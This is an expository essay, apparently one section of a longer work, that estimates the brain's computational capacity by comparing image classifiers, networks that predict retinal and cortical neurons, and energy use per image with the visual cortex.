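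As with ResNet-50, some of the gain comes from training rather than extra operations per image. CoAtNet-2 scores 84.1% after training on ImageNet's standard set of 1.28 million photographs, and 87.1% when it first trains on a set of 12.7 million.

The published counts are probably of MACs. Dai and colleagues give 190.7 billion for ViT-L/16, a transformer with 24 layers that describes each of 576 patches with 1,024 numbers. Besides attention, which takes 4nd² + 2n²d MACs, each layer has simpler operations that take 8nd², so the total should be

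24 × (12 × 576 × 1,024² + 2 × 576² × 1,024) = 1.9e11 MACs.

That matches the published figure without doubling. If Tan and Le counted the same way, every brain estimate in the table should double, but the ratios between them would stay the same.

The formula requires the network that does the cortex's job with the fewest operations. EfficientNet-B2 matches one person's top-five accuracy of 94.9% on ImageNet, so CoAtNet-7's extra operations provide more accuracy than the comparison needs. ImageNet may be too easy a test of human vision, which would make a larger network a safer stand-in. But the estimate would then depend on an opinion about how much larger the network should be, as Carlsmith's does.

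Zarncke's result lies inside Carlsmith's middle range of 1e15 to 1e16 because Carlsmith starts with a small network and multiplies its compute by guesses, while Zarncke starts with a large one and assumes that V1 does only what the network does. If Zarncke had used Carlsmith's lowest share, 1% of V1, his estimate would have been 8e17. After collecting most of the data, he listed several things the visual cortex does that the network doesn't and concluded that his initial assumption was wrong.

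### What else the visual cortex does

Some of V1's activity does not come from the image. Carlsmith cites Stringer and colleagues (2018), who showed mice photographs from ImageNet while the animals moved freely. The movements predicted activity in V1, and the same neurons carried signals about both the movements and the photographs. Saleem and colleagues (2017) had mice run along a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places. A purely visual neuron would respond equally to both, but V1's responses changed with the animal's estimate of its position.

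V1 also seems to fill in things the eye never receives. Chong and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of people watching a striped pattern that jumped between two orientations and appeared to rotate. They reconstructed the orientation in between from V1 activity, although that orientation had never been on the screen. V1 neurons also respond less and less to a predictable stimulus, and they change with experience, while the weights of an ordinary classifier stay fixed once training ends.

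It is hard to say how much of V1's capacity this takes. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded 307 neurons in monkey V1. The image could explain more than 15% of the variation in spiking in only about half of them, and in that half it explained 28% on average. The remaining variation may reflect signals about other things, or it may be random, in which case matching it would take little or no computation. Another uncertainty is that the two experiments on movement and position used mice, whose V1 may work differently from that of humans.

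Vision researcher Kate Storrs told Carlsmith that naming a picture's main object uses only a small part of the visual system's abilities (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs, June 11, 2020*, 2020). People also see a three-dimensional space they can move through, and the depth, orientation, material and possible uses of the objects in it. She guessed that recognising an object comes on top of this description. She also said that 20% to 30% of V1 neurons don't appear to respond to visual input, and that people overestimate how rich their vision is, since it is neither sharp nor in colour at the edges.

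A simple way to allow for the other functions is to add up the computation used by networks that perform some of them. On live video at 30 frames per second, LowFormer-B3 classifies images at 3.7e11 FLOP/s, YOLO26x detects objects at 5.8e12, LSNet-B segments the scene at 3.7e11, and comparing frames for motion takes 3.5e11. The total is 7e12 FLOP/s, which is 700 times Carlsmith's starting figure. Dividing it by the visual cortex's share of neurons gives 7e13 to 7e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The sum leaves out depth, materials, prediction and the guidance of action, but it also counts the computation of early features four times, although a single network could share those features between tasks.

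Any estimate that uses V1 alone will tend to be too high for the whole brain, because it attributes all the network's computation to a small region when a larger one does the equivalent work. The later layers of a classifier respond to whole objects and complex shapes, which the brain processes largely in areas beyond V1. Amodei suggested V1 for this reason, as a cautious choice. Nobody knows how far this offsets the opposite error, which comes from neglecting V1's other activity.

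### Categories, resolution and adversarial images

A classifier trained on ImageNet sorts images into a thousand categories, but people can recognize many more. Carlsmith cites one estimate of 30,000 kinds of object, which its author considered generous, and another of about 5,000 individual faces. Storrs doubted that the number of categories means much. Somebody who sees a chair recognizes it at once as a chair, but also sees how it differs from other chairs and can group it with other things in whatever way suits the moment.

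Adding categories can, by itself, require little extra computation. EfficientNet-B2 ends with about 1,400 numbers that describe the image, and its last layer multiplies each of them by a weight for every category. That takes 1.4 million MACs for a thousand categories and 42 million for 30,000, which increases the whole network's computation by about 4%. Telling 30,000 categories apart may also require a better description of the image, and so a larger network, but how much larger can't be calculated from the last layer.

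Resolution is easier to adjust for, because the computation needed for convolution grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The retina condenses the signals from its 120 million rods before they reach the cortex, so Zarncke's comparison of those rods with CoAtNet-7's quarter of a million pixels exaggerates the gap. An image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours contains about 790,000 numbers, close to the million fibres of one optic nerve. Correcting for resolution would therefore change his estimate very little.

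Adversarial examples are much harder to allow for. These are images altered slightly to make a network commit a gross mistake, such as calling a school bus an ostrich. In 2020 Carlsmith described networks as notoriously vulnerable to them and left open whether people have a similar weakness. Researchers had also collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that caused networks to fail. Nobody could say how many operations a network would need to be as hard to fool as a person, so adversarial examples could not be used to set an upper limit on q.

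### Altered images

Until a few years ago, people had a clear advantage on distorted or unfamiliar images. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and found that networks were more than 5 percentage points better than people on ordinary images, but that people generally did better on altered ones. Barbu and colleagues (2019) found that detectors did 40% to 45% worse on ObjectNet, whose photographs were taken to avoid the usual settings and angles, than on other tests.

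Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested whether this advantage remains in *LAION-C*. Blur and noise are no longer a fair test for networks trained on billions of web images, because many of those images are blurry or noisy. The researchers invented six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes. Nineteen people completed a total of 11,400 trials in a dark laboratory. In each trial, they saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The researchers gave similar images to 58 vision models and tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o on a subset.

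The best models did about as well as the best people on three of the distortions, and far better on stickers, overlaid shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark. People beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. By this test, q could be 1 or less for the best models. The comparison slightly favors the models, because many had trained on ImageNet photographs and had many background clues to choose from, which Li and colleagues think they used.

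The networks that do well are large. One of the transformers in the study splits an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches. It has 32 layers and uses 1,280 numbers per patch, so by the formula above it needs about 3.9e11 MACs, roughly 400 times as many operations as EfficientNet-B2. Even so, its scores ranged from 25% on stickers to 88% on the checkerboard. Older and smaller networks such as the ResNets were much further behind people on the mosaic, the lines and a distortion that imitates a digital glitch. Carlsmith's guess of 100 to 1,000 times for better generalisation therefore looks reasonable, though the large networks also learned from far more images, and the study does not separate the effect of size from that of training data.

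Equal accuracy does not mean that people and machines get the same images wrong. To measure this, researchers use error consistency, which compares how often two observers agree with how often they would agree by chance. Suppose each is right on 90% of the images. By chance, both would be right or both wrong on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them.

If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. Li and colleagues found values from 0 to about 0.4 between people and models, no higher than those for models from several years earlier.

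In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared human and model errors at matched levels of difficulty. They reanalysed an older set of human answers to images distorted in 65 combinations of type and strength, with four people tested on each, and ranked the combinations by how far human accuracy fell. Models were usually more accurate than people on clear images, but people often did better on heavily blurred ones. No model's errors agreed with people's as closely as people's errors agreed with one another's. With mild distortions, though, several models chose the same wrong label as a person almost as often as another person did.

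A machine can perform at a human level while making different mistakes, so error consistency has no direct bearing on q. Different mistakes do, however, weaken the assumption behind p that a classifier carries out a definable part of the cortex's work. A system that succeeds by using the background, for instance, has done a different job from one that recognises the object's shape. *ORIC* (2025) reports that vision-language models still struggle with objects in settings where they don't belong.

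### Unfamiliar viewpoints

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues rotated computer models of 51 objects to odd angles and had people and networks choose between two names for each. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on the rotated objects. The best classifier scored 70.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model that Google has since replaced, scored 97.7%.

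The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images because an EfficientNet got them wrong, which put similar networks at a disadvantage. On the images that the EfficientNet got right, people were still almost perfect, while the best classifier reached 82%. The selection therefore explains part of the gap, but not most of it.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) describes a test of matching objects across viewpoints without naming them. Each trial shows three pictures, two of the same object from different sides and one of a different object, and the task is to pick out the different one. More than 300 people completed 25,000 trials on furniture, other everyday things and invented shapes. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect score, people averaged 78.9 and a network called VGGT averaged 83.0, a difference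 small enough to be chance. DINOv2, a large network that learned from single images, scored only 28.5.

VGGT's first stage is DINOv2. The rest of the model was trained to work out depth and camera position from several views of the same scene, and VGGT had no training on the task itself. It still reached human accuracy on this aspect of shape, using a skill that ordinary classifiers lack. People also did worse on the trials where VGGT was less confident, with 63.0% correct where its confidence was lowest and 92.5% where it was highest.

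It pays for that skill in operations. VGGT has about a billion parameters and cuts each image into 37 by 37 patches. At two FLOPs per parameter for each patch, it needs roughly

2 × 1e9 × 1,369 = 2.7e12 FLOPs per image

which is about the same as CoAtNet-7 and more than a thousand times the cost of EfficientNet-B2. The test runs the network on all three pairs of pictures, or six images in all, so each decision takes about 1.6e13 FLOPs. A leaner network might do as well, since VGGT's designers were not trying to find the cheapest way to compare two chairs.

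When Ollikka and colleagues showed each rotated object for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, people's accuracy dropped towards that of the classifiers. With no time limit, people took 2.0 seconds on average. People can therefore recognise ordinary objects at ten images per second, but not objects in unusual poses. In 2 seconds, a machine running at 1e10 FLOP/s can perform 2e10 FLOPs, enough to run EfficientNet-B2 twenty times or CoAtNet-2 once on a single image.

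The same mismatch affects Carlsmith's starting estimate of 1e10 FLOP/s, which combines the accuracy of a person who labelled photographs slowly with the speed of a person who glances at them. He notes that labelling takes much longer than recognition. If the labeller needed 20 seconds for each photograph, EfficientNet-B2 could match the labeller's accuracy and speed at 5e7 FLOP/s.

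## Networks trained to reproduce recorded neurons

Classifiers can stand in for part of the visual system because they do one of the same tasks. Researchers can also train a network to imitate the cells directly. They record neurons while an animal looks at images, give the network the same images, and adjust its weights until its outputs match the recorded firing. They can then count the trained network's operations per cell without guessing how much of the region is used for each task.

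An edge-finding program can report its edges in any form, as long as it finishes before the next frame. A network that predicts a ganglion cell's firing should need more computation, because it has to reproduce how strongly the cell fires in each hundredth of a second, including any quirks that the rest of the brain ignores. But nobody has to know what a cell is for to predict its firing, so a good model may also reproduce functions that a programmer would have left out.

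A neuron's response varies even when the same image is repeated, and no model can predict this random variation from the image. Researchers therefore score a model against the explainable variance, which is the total variance minus the random part. Suppose a neuron's spike counts have a variance of 10 over a whole experiment and an average variance of 7 among repeats of the same image. The explainable variance is 10 − 7 = 3. A model that accounts for 1.5 of this explains 50% of the explainable variance but 15% of the total.

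### The cost of a model retina

*Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-layer network trained to predict the firing of ganglion cells in salamander retinas. The researchers recorded the cells while showing the retinas 50 minutes of photographs that changed every second and jittered as they would during small eye movements.

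The network's input is a grid of 50 by 50 squares, each 50 micrometres wide on the retina, over the last 400 milliseconds in 40 steps. Its first layer has eight filters, each covering 15 by 15 squares and all 40 steps. The second has another eight, which cover 11 by 11 positions in each of the first layer's eight channels. In the third layer, each ganglion cell adds up all the second layer's outputs with its own weights. Every 10 milliseconds, the network performs:

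- first layer: 36 × 36 × 8 × 15 × 15 × 40 = 9.3e7 MACs;
- second layer: 26 × 26 × 8 × 8 × 11 × 11 = 5.2e6 MACs;
- third layer: 26 × 26 × 8 = 5,408 MACs for each ganglion cell.

The network performs about 1e10 MACs, or 2e10 FLOPs, per second, which agrees with the figure that Stephen Baccus, one of the researchers, gave Carlsmith. Nearly all of this computation is in the first two layers, and it is the same for one ganglion cell as for a thousand. The computation per cell therefore depends on how many cells share these layers.

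| Cells sharing the network | FLOP/s for the network | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for a million cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0e10 | 2e10 | 2e16 |
| 10 | 2.0e10 | 2e9 | 2e15 |
| 676 | 2.0e10 | 3e7 | 3e13 |
| 2,500 | 2.2e10 | 9e6 | 9e12 |

A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells. Carlsmith assumed 2,500 cells, one for each square in the input, which gives about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell and 1e13 FLOP/s for a human retina. He acknowledged that he had no clear way to choose the number of cells.

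There is a way to avoid choosing it. The first two layers apply the same filters everywhere, so a larger retina only means running them at more positions. The human retina's 11 square centimetres contain 440,000 squares of the size in the experiment. At each one, the first layer needs 72,000 MACs and the second 7,744, so the total is

(440,000 × 79,744 + 1e6 × 5,408) × 100 × 2 = 8e12 FLOP/s.

This is close to Carlsmith's figure. The calculation applies a salamander model to a human eye, though, which sees much finer detail at the centre of gaze. Halving the width of the squares while keeping the area each filter covers the same would multiply the computation in the first two layers by 16. But human ganglion cells near the centre of gaze collect light from smaller areas, which would allow smaller filters.

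Batty, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, used primate cells and a recurrent network, which feeds its previous outputs back in as inputs. By Carlsmith's account, it takes a patch of 31 by 31 pixels and has two layers of 50 units, which comes to

(31 × 31 + 50) × 50 + (50 + 50) × 50 = 55,550 MACs

every 0.83 milliseconds, or 1.3e8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounded this to 1e8 and assigned the whole network to a single cell, so his total for the retina is 1e14. But the design lets neurons share features. If a hundred cells that view the same patch could share the network, the cost would fall to a little over 1e6 FLOP/s each.

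Moravec estimated 1e9 calculations per second for the same retina, using edge and motion filters. Scaling his figure up to the whole brain gave 1e12 to 1e15. Scaling the two networks up by the same factors gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s, which is mostly above the range Carlsmith got from counting synapses and spikes. Carlsmith took this as weak evidence that the brain might need more than his range.

### Oversized models or real complexity

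The factor of 10,000 between Moravec's figure and the first network's is easy to trace. A single filter that covers 5 by 5 points and runs ten times a second needs 25 × 10 × 2 = 500 FLOP/s, about half of Moravec's allowance for each ganglion cell. The first layer of the salamander network has 8 filters instead of one. Each covers 225 squares instead of 25 and looks at 40 moments instead of one, and the network updates 100 times a second instead of 10:

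500 × 8 × 9 × 40 × 10 = 1.4e7 FLOP/s at each position.

Some of this extra computation seems necessary to predict the cells' responses. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried different numbers of filters and chose eight, the smallest number that gave close to the best predictions. Models with a single filter and a threshold did much worse. Although the network was trained only on natural scenes, it also reproduced several abilities that Moravec's filter lacks. It anticipated the position of a moving bar, responded when a bar reversed direction, adjusted its sensitivity to contrast, and fired when a regular series of flashes stopped. An identical network trained on randomly flickering squares reproduced only some of these effects.

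The computation for the large filters is easier to reduce. During training, the researchers built each 15-by-15 filter from a sequence of 3-by-3 filters, then merged the sequence into one. Because there is no threshold between the small filters, the two versions give exactly the same output. The sequence has 6,336 weights, compared with 72,000 after merging. If both convolution layers use the unmerged filters, the network needs 1.5e7 MACs per step instead of 9.9e7. Repeating the calculation for the whole human retina gives 2e12 FLOP/s instead of 8e12. Over half of the remaining computation is in the third layer, where every cell takes inputs from an area up to 1.3 millimetres wide, and many of those weights may be unnecessary.

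A program might save more computation by keeping running averages of the recent past, which take a few operations to update, instead of repeating all 40 steps every 10 milliseconds. The network's designers had no reason to look for these savings, because they wanted to understand the retina and training took only about eight hours on one graphics processor.

Carlsmith suspected that the networks were larger than necessary to do what the retina does. He was surprised that the functions missing from Moravec's estimate could increase it by four or five orders of magnitude. He also pointed out that EfficientNet-B2 classifies ten colour images a second, each 224 by 224 pixels, at 1e10 FLOP/s. That is half of what the salamander network uses on a grid of 2,500 grey squares, and the classifier presumably has to detect edges as well.

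Neither network is a complete model of the retina. Carlsmith reports that Batty and colleagues captured about 80% of the explainable variance. For a 2019 version of the salamander study, he gives a correlation of just over 0.7 between predicted and recorded firing, compared with a reliability of 0.8. Reliability is the correlation between a cell's average responses in different sets of trials. Both averages contain noise, so a perfect model without noise could score higher than 0.8, up to √0.8 = 0.89. The network therefore explained about 0.7² / 0.8, or 61%, of the explainable variance. It also does not process colour and has no memory beyond 400 milliseconds, so it cannot adapt slowly to the light. Adding slow adaptation should take little computation, since the neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three variables can capture light adaptation. Nobody knows how much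 computation the unexplained 39% would take to reproduce, or whether a person would notice if it were missing.

Both explanations are probably right in part. The retina does more than detect edges, but the exact saving from the small filters shows that the published network's operation count doesn't measure how complicated the retina is. A fair comparison would need the network that reaches a given accuracy with the fewest operations, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for the one with the fewest filters.

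### Predicting cells in the cortex

Predictions are less accurate in the cortex. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of model. One predicted each neuron's response with a fitted weighted sum of features that a network had learned from classifying photographs. The other was a three-layer network trained only on the recordings. Yamins and colleagues (2014) had earlier used the first approach on two later areas of the ventral stream, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many cells respond to whole objects. Carlsmith collected the models' accuracy scores.

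| Area | Model | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Features from a classifier | 51.6% |
| V1 | Three layers, trained on recordings | 49.8% |
| V4 | Second-to-last layer of an object-recognition network | 51.7% |
| IT | Top layer of the same network | 48.5% |

These models outperform earlier ones but still leave most of the variance in V1 firing unexplained. In the neurons that Cadena and colleagues kept, an average of only 28% of the variance was explainable, so the better model accounted for about 0.516 × 0.28 = 14% of the total. Assuming that it explains none of the variance in the neurons they excluded halves this to 7%, the same as Carlsmith's minimum for the share of V1's work that a classifier does.

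The networks that predict best are not always the largest. In macaque V1, *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (2019) found that a network with two convolution layers outperformed various other models. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023) compared many networks on recordings from mice and found no advantage in having more than about a dozen layers. Networks with four convolution layers did as well as some with more than a hundred. The mouse visual system has fewer stages than the primate one, so the mouse result may not hold for people.

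Models of V4 have since become good enough for researchers to experiment on them instead of on the animal. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) uses a model based on recordings from three macaques, made with calcium imaging, which detects neural activity from the light given off by a dye or protein. The researchers test the model with shapes and textures to map what different parts of V4 respond to. The model predicts the average activity in squares of cortex 90 micrometres wide, each covering many neurons. These averages are less noisy than recordings of single cells, so predicting them well would give little evidence of how much computation is needed to predict each neuron.

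Predicting the activity of every neuron in the cortex could take far more computation than performing the cortex's function, even if the predictions share one small network. If a classifier provides 1,000 useful features and each V1 neuron is modelled as a weighted sum of them, updated ten times a second, each neuron requires 20,000 FLOP/s. For V1's 3e8 neurons, the lower of the two counts, the sums alone would take 6e12 FLOP/s, which is 600 times what EfficientNet-B2 needs to classify images at the same rate. Computing the features would add very little. If many of V1's neurons carry overlapping information, a program would need most of these sums to reproduce the recordings but not to see.

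### Compressing the models

A large network can be useful for learning to predict neurons' responses even if a small one could make the same predictions afterwards. Recordings are scarce, and a network already trained on many photographs needs fewer recordings to learn from. To build the 2025 model of V4, the researchers first adapted a large vision network, the teacher, to recordings from monkeys. They then used it to predict V4's responses to a large collection of other images, trained a much smaller student network on those predictions, and finally adjusted the student to fit the real recordings.

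Other groups have compressed models of individual V4 neurons so that people could understand them. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, noted that the usual models have hundreds of filters, which makes it hard to see what any one neuron responds to. They used compressed networks to look for a small set of filters for each neuron. Cowley and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained on macaque recordings and shrank it into what Cowley calls a compact form, according to WBHM's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*.

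This work supports the view that the original models are oversized, since a large network can lose many of its parts and still predict a particular cell's responses well. It is harder to derive a lower estimate for the brain from these results. Researchers usually report how many weights they removed, but a convolution layer uses each weight at many positions, so the number of operations may not fall by the same factor. In the salamander network, for example, splitting up the first layer's filters cuts its weights by a factor of 11 but its operations by only 7.5.

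Compressing the model of each neuron separately can also lose the benefit of sharing computation between neurons. The full salamander network can serve 2,500 cells at 2.2e10 FLOP/s. If each cell instead had its own compact network that needed 1% of the full network's computation, the 2,500 networks would need 5e11 FLOP/s, more than twenty times as much. Compact models help most if they use the same early filters, because a single program could then run those filters once for all the cells.

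A compact student model is also trained to reproduce its teacher's errors. If the teacher misses half of the explainable variance, a student that matches it perfectly misses half too. Some of the saving in computation may then come from leaving out the parts of the neuron's behaviour that are hard to model.

### Whether the network computes what the brain computes

A network can predict neurons' activity well and still work quite differently from the brain. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that one trivial fact about a computer could account for half of the variance in its transistors. Similarly, a network that explains half of V1's explainable variance might capture much less than half of what V1 does.

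Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, consider what a model needs beyond reproducing recorded activity. They start from the requirement that the model's parts should correspond to parts of the brain, and the dependencies between them to causes. They add that the model must be complete enough to run and produce the behaviour in question. Because no two brains match cell for cell, they propose judging the match between model and brain by the same rules as the match between two animals. They conclude that some deep networks meet these requirements.

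Kar and DiCarlo (2023), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, imagine a program that predicts exactly what a person will report seeing in any image. Its source code would not explain how the brain produces those reports, because no part of the program has to correspond to visual areas such as V1 or V4. They regard networks whose layers researchers have matched to visual areas as the best models so far, but accept that the match is incomplete.

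For the retina, there is better evidence than the scores. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared their network's internal units with recordings from interneurons, the cells between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells, in different retinas. The network was not trained on those recordings, but its best-matching units resembled the interneurons about as closely as the interneurons resembled one another.

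*Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (Sexton and Love, 2022) proposed a stricter test. If a network layer corresponds to cortical area V4, recordings from V4 should be able to replace that layer's activity. Researchers would record V4 activity while a monkey looks at a car and feed it into the network in place of an image, and the later layers should output "car".

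Researchers fed translated brain activity into VGG-16, a convolutional classifier from 2014, using two sets of human brain scans and one set of electrode recordings from macaques. Because brains and networks use different signals, the researchers first fitted a linear translation that estimates each network unit's activity as a weighted sum of the brain measurements. They then tested it on images they had not used for the fitting. With the scans, translated activity from every visual region let the network name objects more often than chance.

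Earlier studies had paired V1 with a network's early layers and IT with its late ones, but Sexton and Love found that all the regions, including V1, worked best when they replaced late layers. The macaque recordings, which covered V4 and IT, gave the same result. Sexton and Love suggest that V1 and V4 mainly carry information about edges and textures but also receive some information about the object from later areas. The timing in the macaques fits this explanation. V4's overall firing predicted later firing in IT first, as expected if signals travel forward, but information about the object's category appeared to travel from IT back to V4 first.

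One objection is that brain scans are too coarse to replace an early layer, which needs fine detail and has far more units than a scan has measurements. Sexton and Love reply that anyone who claims a correspondence needs data good enough to support it. They also found that the network tended to remove noise added to its early layers, not amplify it. This answers the charge that errors build up from layer to layer, but better recordings might still reveal a match between V1 and the early layers.

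Their result matters most for estimates that assign part of a classifier's computation to V1. A model of V1 that stops at the early layers leaves out feedback from later areas, and an ordinary classifier has no such feedback. The result matters less for estimating how much computation would be enough. If a network produced the right output spikes for every image, the rest of the brain could use them regardless of how the network computed them. No network has come close to that in the cortex, and a network that works differently from the brain is more likely to fail on images unlike those in its training. The salamander models trained on flickering squares predicted the cells' responses to the squares well but failed on images unlike them.

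## Energy use and speed

The energy a system uses on an image is the number of operations it performs multiplied by the energy each operation takes. A system can do badly on one of these and well on the other. Carlsmith compares the brain with the V100 chip, which draws 300 watts and can perform 1e14 FLOP/s. That comes to

300 / 1e14 = 3e-12 joules per FLOP.

If the brain did the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it would use 2e-14 joules per FLOP, 150 times less than a V100. V1, with 0.3% of the brain's neurons, would then perform 3e12 FLOP/s on 0.06 watts. EfficientNet-B2 needs 1e10 FLOP/s to classify ten images a second, which would take 0.03 watts on a fully utilized V100. The chip would use half as much energy as V1, despite using 150 times as much per operation, because the network performs 300 times fewer operations. V1 does much besides classifying images, so this comparison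 doesn't prove that the chip needs less energy for vision, but energy per operation alone can't show which needs less either.

### The power of the brain and its visual areas

The usual figure of 20 watts for the brain comes from the sugar it burns. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, cites a median of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute for young adults. Each milligram releases about 15.6 joules:

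77 × 15.6 / 60 = 20 watts.

Some estimates of the brain's power use are about half the 20-watt figure. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives 9.6 watts for the brain and 4.4 for the cortex, apparently because it counts only the energy that reaches ATP, the molecule that powers most work inside cells. The rest of the energy in glucose turns to heat while cells make the ATP. A chip's power rating also includes wasted energy, so 20 watts is the fairer comparison.

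Zarncke gives V1 a volume of 11 cubic centimetres and a power of 0.18 watts. Lennie's figures lead to almost the same result. He has the cortex using 44% of the brain's glucose in a volume of 475 cubic centimetres, so V1's share is

20 × 0.44 × 11 / 475 = 0.20 watts.

Counting neurons gives a lower estimate. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) divides 3.09 watts of ATP among 16.3 billion cortical neurons. At that rate, V1's 280 million neurons would use 0.05 watts of ATP, or about 0.1 watts of glucose. If the whole visual cortex makes up 10% to 20% of the brain's volume, it uses roughly 2 to 4 watts. Each retina uses perhaps 7 to 20 milliwatts, the range assumed earlier to scale Moravec's estimate by energy.

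### Energy per image

Zarncke set V1's 0.18 watts against 13 watts for CoAtNet-7, which would make the network 72 times as expensive to run. He calculated the 13 watts by assuming that a chip performs 2e12 FLOPs for every joule:

2.6e12 FLOPs × 10 images per second / 2e12 = 13 watts.

The comparison also assumes that V1 does everything the network does and nothing else. Replacing CoAtNet-7 with the smaller EfficientNet-B2 reverses the result, because EfficientNet-B2 would need only 0.005 watts on the same chip, a thirty-sixth of what V1 uses. If the published counts for these networks are of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), the power estimates for both networks double.

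Real devices perform far fewer FLOPs per joule than Zarncke assumed. In Nottebaum and colleagues' 2026 tests, LowFormer-B3 took 33 milliseconds per image on the Jetson TX2. Nvidia's higher power setting for that computer is 15 watts, so an image takes up to 0.5 joules. At 0.5 joules per image, the computer performs 2.4e10 FLOPs per joule, about an eightieth of Zarncke's figure. The T4 is more efficient. It runs YOLO26x in 11.8 milliseconds per image and draws no more than 70 watts. At 70 watts, it performs 2.3e11 FLOPs per joule.

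| System | Power (watts) | Images per second | Joules per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retina | 0.007 to 0.02 | 10 | 0.0007 to 0.002 |
| V1 | 0.18 | 10 | 0.018 |
| Visual cortex | 2 to 4 | 10 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Whole brain | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| EfficientNet-B2, Zarncke's assumed chip | 0.005 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| CoAtNet-7, Zarncke's assumed chip | 13 | 10 | 1.3 |
| LowFormer-B1, Jetson TX2 | up to 15 | 85 | up to 0.18 |
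| LowFormer-B3, Jetson TX2 | up to 15 | 30 | up to 0.5 |
| YOLO26x (detection), T4 | up to 70 | 85 | up to 0.8 |

The energy figures in the Jetson and T4 rows combine measured times with rated power rather than measured power. By these estimates, a small computer uses about as much energy to classify an image as the visual cortex uses in a tenth of a second, and 10 to 30 times as much as V1 uses in that time. The Jetson dates from 2017, so a newer device should use less energy.

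All the biological figures are averages, and the brain uses most of its energy whether or not there is anything to look at. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports an analysis by Sharna Jamadar's laboratory, which found that a brain busy with a task uses only 5% more energy than a resting one. The change is larger in the areas doing the work. According to Lennie, glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% between darkness and a rich flickering display. At that ratio, if V1 uses 0.18 watts when the eyes are open, seeing accounts for 0.06 watts, or 0.006 joules per image. Whether to use the total or the increase depends on the question. A robot designer has to supply the idle power too, and an animal's visual cortex needs energy all night.

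### Where the brain's energy goes

A spike lets charged atoms leak across the membranes of the cell that fires and the cells that receive it, and pumps then use ATP to push them back. Lennie estimates that one cortical spike uses 2.4e9 ATP molecules, which supply about 2.4e-10 joules. Of this energy, 52% goes to the voltage changes the spike causes in receiving neurons and 33% to sending it along the axon, the cell's output fibre. Most of the rest goes to the dendrites and to releasing and recycling the chemical signal.

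Spikes are nevertheless a small part of the total. Lennie attributes 13% of the cortex's energy to them and 38% to keeping neurons and glia charged while they wait. About half goes on upkeep unrelated to signalling. What is left for spikes sets the average firing rate:

3.9e20 ATP per minute / (2.2e9 ATP per spike × 1.9e10 neurons × 60) = 0.16 spikes per second.

This calculation uses 2.2e9 ATP molecules per spike because the pumps account for only that part of a spike's energy use. Even when Lennie adjusted every uncertain input to lower the energy needed per spike, the estimated rate was still less than one spike per second per neuron.

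Levy and Calvert (2021) divide the energy budget differently in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. A preprint of the same work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts of ATP for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as computation. More than half of the energy per spike in Lennie's estimate is used at the receiving neurons, which add up their inputs, and counting all of that as computation would bring the two figures much closer. Either way, only a small part of the brain's 20 watts goes to anything resembling arithmetic.

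The brain can save energy by having few neurons active at once, because firing takes much more energy than resting. By Lennie's figures, a neuron that fires ten spikes in 200 milliseconds uses 2.4e10 ATP molecules on those spikes, but needs only 1.7e8 to stay charged for that long.

| Code | Neurons | Active at once | ATP molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, any combination of neurons | 10 | 5 on average | 1.2e11 |
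| A different pair for each object | 46 | 2 | 5.6e10 |
| A different neuron for each object | 1,000 | 1 | 2.0e11 |

Representing each object by a pair of active neurons out of 46, or about 4%, uses less than half as much energy as the binary code, though it takes more than four times as many neurons. Using one neuron per object produces fewer spikes, but keeping a thousand cells charged takes more energy than this saves. In the models Lennie cites, the best proportion of active neurons is between 1% and 4%. He estimates that about 1.6% to 4% of neurons are active at any moment, even in strongly stimulated visual cortex.

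The synapses also seem to use energy efficiently. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the connection between the retina and the brain's visual relay. The natural current at each spike was close to the one that carried the most information per unit of energy. A stronger current would have carried more information in total, but less per unit of energy.

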